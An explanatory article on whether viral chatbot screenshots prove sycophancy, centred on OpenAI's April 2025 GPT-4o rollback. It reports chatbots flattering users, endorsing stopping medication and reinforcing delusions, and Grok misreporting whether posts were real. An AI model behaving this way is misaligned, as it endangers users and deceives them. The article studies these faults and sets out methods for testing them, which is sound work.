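# Viral screenshots as evidence of chatbot sycophancy, with the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

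## What a chatbot screenshot shows and what counts as sycophancy

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer messages with text from a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of writing to continue a text. People post screenshots of these answers, and one popular kind shows the chatbot fawning over its user, for example by calling a dull question brilliant or applauding a plan that would ruin the user. People who share these screenshots often treat them as proof of how the model behaves.

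Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records users' reports that the updated model praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Within days OpenAI began to roll back the update, returning to an earlier version. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

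### The forms of sycophancy

Flattery is the easiest form of sycophancy to spot. A user pastes in a weak four-line poem and asks for an opinion, and the chatbot replies, "This is breathtaking. You have a rare gift, and any editor would be lucky to print it." The poem doesn't justify this praise, so the reply is sycophantic even if it contains no errors about the outside world.

Agreeing with a false claim is different from excessive praise. Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics will clear up my flu, won't they?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, a short course should do it." The answer is wrong because flu is a viral illness and antibiotics do not work on viruses. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of excessive praise in language models, distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it rates that position or the person who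 holds it. A gushing reply about a poem is therefore poor evidence that the same chatbot will agree with false claims. The flu answer might also come from ignorance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model gives the right answer to a neutral question. A reader of the screenshot would have to ask "Do antibiotics treat flu?" in a fresh chat before calling the reply sycophantic rather than merely wrong.

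When a chatbot endorses a bad plan, there is usually no established correct answer to check its reply against. For example, a man might write that he is about to put his pension into a friend's food truck without having told his wife, and the chatbot might reply, "I love your courage. Don't let anyone talk you out of it." *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge who was at fault. When the forum had blamed the poster, eight models still took the poster's side in 42% of cases on average. In one case, the poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Those models are now old, and a forum's verdict does not settle who was morally right, but later work points the same way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions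 and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the query involved deception or illegality.

The most serious form is validating a delusion. A woman writes that a newsreader is sending her coded messages, and the chatbot replies, "You are picking up on something most people miss. What did she tell you tonight?" In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of ChatGPT, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) score such replies separately as delusion reinforcement and use "sycophancy" only for overt praise. Under the broader definition above, the reply is also sycophantic because it validates the user and leaves her worse off.

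### Where warmth stops and sycophancy starts

A reply can be kind without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic: the user has expressed or implied a belief, preference or self-image; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift reduces accuracy or independent judgement. If a user writes that her dog has died and that she blames herself for missing the signs, the reply "Many owners feel this guilt, and it hurts because you loved him" responds to her cue and comforts her. Unless the chatbot also misleads her about what happened, this is ordinary empathy, because the reply is no less accurate for being comforting.

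Not all published measures follow this distinction. *FIGS* (2026), a test for sycophancy in longer conversations, criticizes one widely used scoring method for flagging any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call the concept "fragmented", and this fragmentation can reverse a model's ranking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least on a test of how much models protect the user's self-image.

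Ordinary users apply the word "sycophancy" even more loosely. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, read posts from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and found that some people took even a closing "Would you like me to..." as a sign of people-pleasing. A caption that complains of sycophancy may refer to a habitual phrase or to dangerous advice. The reader has to judge by the exchange, and needs to see the user's message as well as the reply, because "Great idea!" could be a sound response.

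### How a chat product produces a reply

The company's software assembles the text the model receives, and the user's latest message is only one part of it. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Researchers write the reply as y, drawn from a probability distribution π(y | x), where x is all the assembled text and π is the model. A screenshot shows one possible reply and only part of the text the model received.

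| What shapes the reply | What it is | Does a typical screenshot show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained model, which the company updates from time to time | At most a product name |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message | No |
| Custom instructions | The user's own standing requests about how the chatbot should answer | No |
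| Memory | Details from past chats and other stored material | No, unless the reply mentions them |
| Earlier turns | Everything the user and the chatbot have already written in this conversation | Only what fits in the frame |
| Latest message | The question or remark that the chatbot is answering | Usually |
| Random sampling | The element of chance in the choice of words | One outcome out of many |

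Hidden context is everything that shaped a reply but is missing from the image. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can draw on sources including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Temporary chats don't use memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, but a stranger can seldom tell from an image which kind of chat it came from.

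A chatbot's memory of a user can push its replies towards agreement. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, then asked several models for personal advice with and without that background. A memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 16% increase from GPT 4.1 Mini, but no significant change from GPT 5.1. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with invented users and found a smaller effect, with a matching profile placed directly before the question raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The same question can therefore get a more flattering answer in one person's account than in another's, but the size of the difference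 depends on the model.

The product name in a screenshot is not enough to identify the system that produced the reply. Kirgis and colleagues tested nominally the same OpenAI model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. Behaviour can also differ between the consumer app and the API, the interface programmers use to send text to a model directly. Klem and Peters gave four chatbots the same prompts about personal conflicts through both. They rated 81.6% of ChatGPT's replies as sycophantic in the app and 63.6% through the API. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, the rates were 60.5% in the app and 68.3% through the API. They could not tell from their design which feature of the apps was responsible.

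Whether a reply is sycophantic also depends partly on chance. Klem and Peters submitted each prompt three times in the apps, always in a new conversation. For three kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism, the three ratings agreed in only 75.8% of cases. In roughly one case out of four, then, a user could have received either a sycophantic reply or an acceptable one to the same question.

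### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Companies commonly finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Part of the score comes from a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of paired replies to predict which one they will prefer. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and training then amplifies that preference, even if nobody intended to reward false agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically. In its idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward for that reply and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that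 they add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the other 80%, and every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correcting one. The share of agreeing replies then rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2.

It is less clear how strongly real raters favour agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgements and found that the preferred reply was only modestly more likely to be the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For moral claims that called for correction, raters in one collection favoured agreeable replies by 23.4 points, while those in another penalised them by 2.3. The results seem to depend heavily on who does the rating and under what instructions. Training on approval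 is a credible general cause of sycophancy, but a single flattering reply cannot show that it was the cause, because a memory profile or a system prompt can produce the same words without retraining.

### Four claims that one image may have to carry

People use a screenshot to support claims of quite different reach, and each claim needs its own evidence:

- This exchange happened. The evidence is a trustworthy record of the conversation.
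- The model often does this. That takes a count of sycophantic replies set against all relevant exchanges.
- The model has begun to do this. Here one needs a comparable count from an earlier date.
- A particular cause is to blame, such as last week's update. That calls for a comparison in which only the suspected cause differs.

In an invented example, Dana posts a screenshot of a chatbot telling her to quit her job and sell hand-painted doorstops: "The world needs this. Hand in your notice tomorrow." Some readers call it a fake. She replies with a shared link, a page on the chatbot company's own site that displays the conversation, and the doubters accept that the exchange took place. She doesn't mention that her custom instructions read "Be my biggest fan and never discourage me". She also doesn't mention that she asked for a new answer eight times, or that all eight earlier answers advised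 her to try a market stall first.

The link is excellent evidence that the exchange happened, and it proves that the chatbot can produce such a reply under some settings. Dana's readers can't judge from it how often the chatbot does so, because they see one of nine replies and don't know about the other eight. Dana never asked last year's version the same question, so she has no basis for saying that the behaviour is new. Her own instructions would also explain the reply at least as well as a recent update would.

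Even if everyone posted screenshots honestly, the screenshots would not show how often a fault occurs. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had sent one message a week, a fault in one reply per million would have produced 500 genuine examples every week.

Screenshots of this kind have four weaknesses. They lack a denominator, the total number of relevant exchanges, so readers cannot tell how common the bad ones are. The person posting may have cherry-picked the most striking reply out of many. Anyone with modest skills can fabricate the image. And other people cannot reliably reproduce the exchange, because they lack the hidden context and the company may have changed the model since.

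## Checking that the exchange took place

### How people make false screenshots

The simplest way to fake a screenshot is to open a real one in an image editor and type over the chatbot's reply. According to MakeUseOf, a consumer technology site, this takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills. Careless editing leaves traces, such as a mismatched font or misplaced button.

Changing the text in a web browser leaves no such traces. Tools built into the browser let the user rewrite the words on a page before taking the screenshot, and the browser displays the false words in the correct font and position. The change exists only on that one screen, and reloading the page normally restores the original.

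Other people use generator sites, which turn the text they type into a picture. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Monitoring, in a guide to fake tweets for the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), lists generator sites, image editing and browser editing as the three main methods. Generators use templates, so their pictures may show an interface that the real product no longer uses. AI image tools can now draw a whole screen from a description and forge papers and photographs that seem to support it.

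A user can get a shocking reply without forging anything, because a chatbot will often say what it is told to say. Suppose Tom writes, "For the rest of this chat, answer every question with 'You are the finest mind of your generation.'" He then asks, "What do you think of my essay?" and crops the picture to the last two messages. An image analyst will find no altered pixels, the page will look the same after a reload, and the company's records will match the picture, because the chatbot did write the reply. To learn that Tom dictated it, a reader would need to see his first message.

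This trick, often called "repeat after me", also works where chatbots post in public. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on someone's behalf. The Daily Dot reported that one X user posted screenshots showing how they had directed their own bot to publish a plan there to "overthrow humanity".

### Finding the first post and comparing the interface

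Copies of a screenshot lack the original post's caption, date and replies, any of which may show that the poster was joking or that the picture is old. The first step is therefore to find the earliest post and look at the account behind it. Sardarizadeh recommends a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, and web archives, which may hold posts that the author has since deleted.

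On 18 June 2024, a post on X appeared to show that a Russian propaganda account had run out of credit for GPT-4o and published the error message by mistake. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) describes the investigation that followed. One screenshot of the original post showed five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. Most people who saw the story therefore saw it secondhand. Anyone who checked the original account would have found it picking arguments with strangers on subjects as varied as fantasy games and whether the earth is flat.

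If the original exchange was public, a search can show whether it took place. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, checked the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication. According to 9to5Mac, he linked two of them to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist. A ChatGPT conversation is private unless its user publishes it, so a stranger can't look it up. Tracing the screenshot can reveal that it is an old image presented as new or an altered copy, but it can't show that the first version is genuine.

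The next check is to compare the screenshot with the product as it looked on that date and on that kind of device. In the June 2024 hoax, the supposed error message contained invalid code and the wrong name for OpenAI's model. Anyone familiar with the real messages could have spotted both faults. A perfect match proves much less, because editing the text in a browser leaves the rest of the interface unchanged.

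A mismatch doesn't prove forgery either, because companies often change their apps and test new features on some users first, and software sometimes breaks. In September 2024 a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a screenshot of a conversation that ChatGPT seemed to have started by asking, "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" ChatGPT normally waits for the user to write first, so the screenshot looked wrong. Beebom's *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Did Message Users First, But It Won't Anymore* reports that some people said SentuBill had manipulated the image, while others said it was a transcript from ChatGPT's voice mode.

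### What a shared link reveals and omits

SentuBill answered the doubters with a shared link, and the page did show ChatGPT speaking first. Such a link is much better evidence than a picture because the text comes from the company's server, so the poster can't change it with an image editor. This holds only if readers open the link themselves and check the address, because a screenshot of a shared page can be faked like any other, and a forger can build a lookalike page on a different site.

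OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents shared links as a replacement for the "burdensome method of sharing screenshots", but the links leave out several things that someone checking a viral post would want to know. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user who shares an individual reply can get a link limited to that reply. Tom could therefore publish a genuine link to his compliment without revealing the message that dictated it.

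Even a link to the whole conversation would not show custom instructions like Dana's, which "won't be shared with shared link viewers", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*.

When a user shares a chat with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the published copy includes all messages sent before then, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. This makes it harder to hide an earlier turn. But Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* says that the copy leaves out files the user attached, so a user could put the instruction to flatter in an attached document that viewers of the link could not read.

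| What a reader may want to check | ChatGPT link from a personal account | Claude public link |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | The conversation, or only one reply | All messages sent before sharing |
| Later turns | Only if the user updates the link | Only if the user updates the link |
| Attached files | Can appear | Left out |
| Custom instructions | Hidden from viewers | Not stated |
| Memory | Not stated | Not stated |
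| Model version | Not stated | Not stated |

Memory and model version matter to anyone using a shared conversation to draw conclusions about a particular model, but OpenAI does not say whether the link preserves either. For scheduled tasks, a separate feature that runs ChatGPT requests at set times, OpenAI says that a shared link excludes saved memories and custom instructions and may preserve the model. Without a similar statement for shared conversations, a reader can't assume that a link shows the memory or model used unless the page displays it.

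The user can also update or delete the copy published at a shared link, and deleting the ChatGPT account removes its shared conversations. Anyone who expects a dispute should save a dated copy in a web archive as soon as the link appears, unless the conversation exposes someone's private life.

A poster may refuse to share a link even when the screenshot is real. People who use ChatGPT through an employer or university may only be able to create links that colleagues in the same workspace can open, and members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can't create public links at all. Others have good reason to keep the conversation private, and they can't restrict a link from a personal account to one journalist or sceptic, because it opens for anyone who has it. Anthropic advises users to "treat a public link as public", since turning it off doesn't remove copies that other people have made.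 Mistral, which makes the chatbot Le Chat, tells its users that they can't revoke access to a shared chat.

Shared pages may also reach people the user didn't have in mind. *Claude Shared Chats on Google?*, an account by the software vendor Aident, reports that Claude users showed in July 2026 that public share pages could appear in Google's results. The news site Axios could still find some shared artifacts, the documents and small programs that Claude produces, but not the conversations it tested. Anthropic says it asks search engines not to list these pages but can't control where people post the links.

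Conversations often contain more personal detail than their owners remember. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, examined 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a third-party browser extension rather than OpenAI's own links. Software flagged about 30,000 of them as containing personal information, a rough figure because such software makes mistakes. When the researchers read 200 conversations themselves, they found that people had disclosed details about others as well as themselves. The most worrying examples of sycophancy tend to involve health, family conflict or delusions, so the people with the most serious evidence may also have the most to lose by publishing it.

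A screen recording is a reasonable alternative. The poster reloads the page on camera, scrolls from the first message to the last, and opens the settings to show the custom instructions. Reloading undoes ordinary edits made in the browser, and scrolling reveals any earlier "repeat after me" message. The settings are less conclusive because users can edit or delete their custom instructions at any time, so an empty box today doesn't prove that it was empty when the chatbot wrote the reply. The poster could also send the account data that OpenAI lets users download, which includes custom instructions, but the poster can alter that file first. A determined forger can fake a recording too, though it takes more work than faking a still image.

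### Independent witnesses

Other users may have seen the same thing. After SentuBill's post, several people in the same Reddit thread described similar experiences. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT 'Coming Alive' Fears*, one wrote that they had asked ChatGPT about health symptoms and that it had messaged them a week later to ask how the symptoms were progressing.

Reports like this make it less likely that one person forged the exchange. They are weaker evidence if they appear only after the original has gone viral, because people copy jokes and misremember what they saw. Witnesses are more credible if they reported the behaviour before hearing of the famous case, or if they are willing to share a link to their own chat. Journalists can also act as witnesses. In May 2024, when people were mocking the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, Tom's Hardware's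 *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem* included only screenshots its reporter had taken himself.

A hoax from January 2026 shows how useful a request for witnesses can be. It involved a viral Reddit post, rather than a chatbot screenshot, and a source who used AI to fabricate support for it. The poster claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company. He alleged that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who seemed to need money most. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it was viewed more than 36 million times on X.

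Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter, asked the poster for proof. Newton received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas, which he admits fooled him at first. He asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the paper, and the poster replied, "Not really." Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can detect SynthID, the invisible watermark Google adds to images made with its AI tools. According to Gemini, Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app Signal.

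The watermark check worked because the forger had used Google's tool. The test looks only for Google's own mark, so finding none would have meant little. Software for detecting AI-written text was less reliable on the same case. When The Verge ran the Reddit post through several detectors and chatbots, five rated it as likely to be AI-generated, two classed it as human writing, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive. Such a test wouldn't help with a chatbot screenshot, since a genuine reply is AI-written and a forger can use another chatbot to write a false one.

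### Asking the company

The company that runs the chatbot may have records that nobody else can see. OpenAI confirmed the event shown in SentuBill's screenshot. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024) quotes a statement from 17 September in which OpenAI said it had fixed a fault. The model had tried to answer a message that "didn't send properly and appeared blank", according to OpenAI, and either gave a generic reply or drew on its memory of the user. The people who doubted the image had been wrong, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a fault in its own product.

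A denial is harder to assess. In May 2024 Google had just introduced AI Overviews, the summaries that Tom's Hardware was collecting, to everyone in the United States. One screenshot appeared to show Google telling a user that it is safe to leave dogs in cars. It got more than 51,000 likes on X in a day, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. Google's 30 May reply to the mockery, titled *AI Overviews*, refers to "a very large number of faked screenshots" and says that dangerous answers about dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression "never appeared". Google admitted that other odd answers were real, and discussed answers about eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

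Google was in the best position to know, but it also had a strong interest in the answer. It published no records that would let an outsider confirm the denial, and it encouraged people to run the searches themselves. That was weak advice by then, because Google had already restricted when the summaries appeared. Tom's Hardware had also warned readers that Google was blocking controversial queries by hand and that the answers varied by chance. Someone who saw no summary could not tell whether it had never existed or Google had removed it. Google's admissions are more persuasive than its denials, because it gained nothing by conceding that the rocks and glue answers were real.

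News reports then blurred what Google had said. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported that Google had called most of the shared screenshots fake. Google had said "a very large number", which could be well under half. Quartz made the opposite mistake when it included a summary advising a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge among the viral cases, without marking it as doubtful. It went on to quote Google's statement that the dangerous answers on depression were fake.

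Asking the chatbot whether a screenshot is real is no substitute for asking the company, because a language model can give a confident answer without any record of what happened. In June 2025 someone asked Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to verify a screenshot of an insulting post attributed to Musk. The Hill's *Musk rebukes Grok for verifying fabricated X post* reported that Grok said the post had "likely existed", although it was fabricated. A month later Grok made the reverse error. Its account had published a reply about Musk's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, written as though Musk were speaking. After the reply disappeared, Grok told users that screenshots of it were fake, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*.

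### How many viral screenshots are fake

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what share of viral chatbot screenshots are fake. The share can't be estimated from the documented cases, because journalists and companies investigate the posts that attract the most attention. These cases do suggest that fakes become more common when a product is visibly malfunctioning, as AI Overviews was in May 2024. Grok may be another example. On 9 July 2025, the day after a series of real outbursts by the chatbot, an X user attached a public note to a Grok screenshot, saying the screenshot was fake. The note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2025), offers no evidence except the lack of a credible source, so it may be wrong.

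The closest thing to a measurement is in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which looks at human steering of agents on the forum Moltbook rather than at forged images. The agents normally wake up on a timer, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it at odd moments will make the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting alone and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

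Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans, and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one grew out of the platform's design, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement, since a technical fault could also disturb an agent's rhythm. Li's other signals, such as promotional language, were not significantly associated with it. A 44-hour shutdown provides better evidence. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with people closely managing those accounts. These figures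 can't be used to estimate how often people forge ChatGPT screenshots.

### What a genuine exchange leaves open

Even when every check confirms that an exchange took place, people can misread it, and what the chatbot says in it can be false. SentuBill's screenshot and link were both genuine, and most people who accepted them concluded that ChatGPT had decided to start a conversation. Laptop Mag at first suggested that OpenAI might be testing a new feature on some users. According to OpenAI, the model was replying to a message that nobody could see. ChatGPT had itself confirmed the mistaken reading. When SentuBill asked, "Did you just message me first?", it answered, "Yes, I did!"

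A genuine reply may also come from a question that hardly anyone asks. Google's search summary did tell people how many rocks to eat. Google said the summary had drawn on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and that "practically no one" had searched for the question before the screenshots spread.

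## Repeating the exchange when its settings are hidden

The natural way to test a screenshot is to send the chatbot the same message. After OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. Its reply included an offer to explore the idea as a metaphor, but also the words "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". Grok's answer began, "Nah, you're not a god".

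One sensible answer is weak evidence that a fault is gone. If the restored version still flattered one in five people who asked this question, Stewart had an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Failing to reproduce a screenshot is also weak evidence against the person who posted it, because chance, hidden context or a change in the model could explain the different result.

### Why the same message can get a different reply

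Random sampling makes replies vary from one new chat to the next, even on the same account and the same day. Dana, whose chatbot told her to quit her job and sell doorstops, got that advice once in nine attempts. If that was the true rate, someone who copied her settings and tried once would have an eight-in-nine chance of getting the sensible advice about a market stall, and might wrongly accuse her of forgery. To test whether chance explains the difference, someone can repeat the message many times under the same settings and count the results.

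If custom instructions are responsible, the poster will keep getting the flattering reply and strangers rarely will. Swapping settings is a quick test. Suppose Dana, the poster, clears her instructions, and a sceptic pastes "Be my biggest fan and never discourage me" into his. Both then repeat the message. If flattery becomes rarer on her account and more common on his, the instructions are the likely cause.

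Memory produces much the same pattern, but a sceptic can't copy the poster's memory, because even the poster may not know which details ChatGPT drew on. The poster has to run this test, sending the message repeatedly in ordinary chats and then in temporary ones. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. A test on one person's account therefore can't show what memory does on another's.

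When a reply is far more emotional than the visible message, or mentions things that nobody in the screenshot has said, earlier turns are probably missing. A stranger who sends only the last message will get a milder reply. The poster can replay the conversation from the start, but the chatbot's second reply will probably differ from the original, and the two conversations will then diverge. Through the API, a tester can supply the original replies as history and request only the last one.

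The length of a conversation can matter as much as its content. When Kirgis and colleagues ran long conversations in the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 reinforced delusions to a similar degree for the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half. One of their graders noted a conversation in which GPT-4o calmed the user for five turns, recommending professional help, and began to escalate after about the seventh, so a tester who stopped at the third turn would have missed the problem.

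In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and others the old one. People with identical settings may then get consistently different replies on the same day, because the version depends on the account rather than the chat. Several people can check for this by each running the same message 15 times and comparing their totals. If one account produces 12 sycophantic replies and another produces one, the difference probably isn't due to chance. OpenAI A/B tested the April update on a small number of users before releasing it.

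ChatGPT may also change models partway through a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement that it might switch sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The tone might then shift abruptly when the user mentions something distressing. A tester can check for this by sending a distressing and a neutral version of the same request.

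When a company silently updates a chatbot, people can reproduce the reply in a screenshot until a certain date, and then nobody can. Detecting such an update requires dated results from the same prompts before and after the change. A new system prompt can alter the model's behaviour without retraining. According to Georgetown Law, an OpenAI model designer said that the April update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

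The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in GPT-5 may be an example. They compared their October 2025 API tests with August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had adapted, for the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a difference in testing methods is less likely to explain the change in GPT-5.

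Once the company withdraws a version, nobody can repeat the exchange on it unless it remains available through another route, such as the API. If it isn't available, a failure to reproduce the exchange doesn't count against the original post. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (posted as sjadler, 8 May 2025) what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. New tests can show how sycophantic the restored version is. To show how much it improved, a tester would also need the withdrawn version's replies to the same prompts, saved during the four days before the rollback.

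### Prompts written to provoke

Some people send a chatbot an insincere message to see whether it will object. These tests can reveal a real weakness because the model receives only text. If it applauds a tester who pretends to have stopped taking medication, it could also applaud a patient who sends the same words. Even one confirmed reply of this kind shows that the safeguards can fail.

It is much harder to infer from a probe how the chatbot treats ordinary users, because the wording may have done most of the work. Consider three messages that Dana could send:

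- "I'm thinking of leaving my job to sell hand-painted doorstops. What do you think?"
- "I'm leaving my job to sell hand-painted doorstops. My family are jealous and I need someone to believe in me."
- "Tell me to leave my job and sell hand-painted doorstops."

A reply of "Hand in your notice tomorrow" is alarming after the first message and less surprising after the second. After the third, it only shows that the chatbot follows instructions. A tester who has provoked a bad reply should gradually remove the pressure from the prompt and record when the behaviour stops.

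Researchers' tests can have the same fault. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) criticize earlier work for putting manipulative language into its prompts, and propose a bet as a more neutral test. In an invented example, a user writes, "My sister and I have bet £20 on the capital of Australia. I said Sydney and she said Canberra. Who wins?" The user doesn't plead for agreement, and the chatbot can't please him without costing his sister £20. But most flattery leaves no one else worse off, so a chatbot that judges bets fairly might still overpraise a bad poem.

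Even a natural-sounding probe can mislead if the tester picks an unusual subject. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes. A tester who asked only about spirituality would overestimate how often Claude is sycophantic when giving personal guidance in general.

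### The checks that users invent

Ordinary users have devised their own tests. Noshin and colleagues used 73 keywords to collect 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users, then looked for recurring accounts of how people recognise sycophancy.

Many users check for stock praise, such as an opening "Beautiful" or "Perfect" in reply to a routine technical question. This check is quick, but it detects only flattery.

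Others test ChatGPT with something whose quality they already know. One person who relied on it for a start-up gave it weak business logic and reported that it supported every suggestion regardless of merit. This staged test is a good one because the tester knows where the flaw is. Adding a sound plan as a control would make it better, since equal praise for both plans would show that the praise doesn't indicate quality.

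Some users pretend to be a different person to see whether the verdict changes. This removes the user's personal stake in the answer, but memory and custom instructions stay active unless the user also turns them off.

People also compare ChatGPT with other chatbots, search engines and books. Some said Claude or Gemini had criticised work that ChatGPT praised, and one advised checking at least three independent sources. Because a harsh reply can be as careless as a flattering one, the comparison is most useful when the sources give reasons the user can check.

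Comparing ChatGPT with its earlier versions from memory is less reliable. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable. OpenAI reported nearly the reverse, saying that it released a sycophantic update in late April and withdrew it within days. The user may have meant another version from that month, but nobody can tell without saved replies.

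Finally, users reword a question and look for contradictions. One user reported that ChatGPT had reversed itself on subjects ranging from dental care to car trouble, and concluded that it was built to agree with people. Random sampling can also produce contradictions, even when the user has expressed no view. Contradictions are a sign of sycophancy when the answers shift toward what the user seems to believe.

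### A procedure for repeated tests

These checks contain most of the parts of a sound test. A tester who wants a result that others can trust should combine them and keep a full record:

1. Copy the original message exactly, including its spelling mistakes. Fortune (2025) reports a warning that subtle differences in wording can change the answer even for the same person. Paraphrases are worth testing too, but as separate prompts.
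2. Start a new chat for every run, with memory off and custom instructions empty. Note the date, the app, the subscription plan and the model name on display.
3. Write down what will count as sycophantic before reading any replies.
4. Choose the number of runs in advance and save every reply. A tester who stops at the first striking answer is cherry-picking.
5. Repeat the runs with the user's stance reversed.
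6. Send the same prompts to another version or model on the same day.
7. Ask someone else to score the replies in random order, without knowing which model or prompt produced them.

For factual questions, step 3 can use a criterion from OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave. Georgetown Law quotes it as requiring that the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". Advice needs a more specific rule. For Dana's message, the rule could be "The reply encourages her to resign and mentions no financial risk."

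Reversing the user's stance separates sycophancy from other kinds of bad advice. In the reversed version Dana writes, "My husband wants me to leave my job and sell doorstops, but I think that's a mistake." If the chatbot urges her to resign in both versions, it recommends resignation too readily. If it supports resignation only when she does, its advice is following her opinion.

Syco-bench, a public set of tests, uses this method to measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument, how far its position follows the user's, and whether it prefers an idea when the user claims credit for it. A fourth test measures whether the model plays along with delusional statements. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a tester can't assume that a model that judges arguments fairly will also avoid playing along with delusions.

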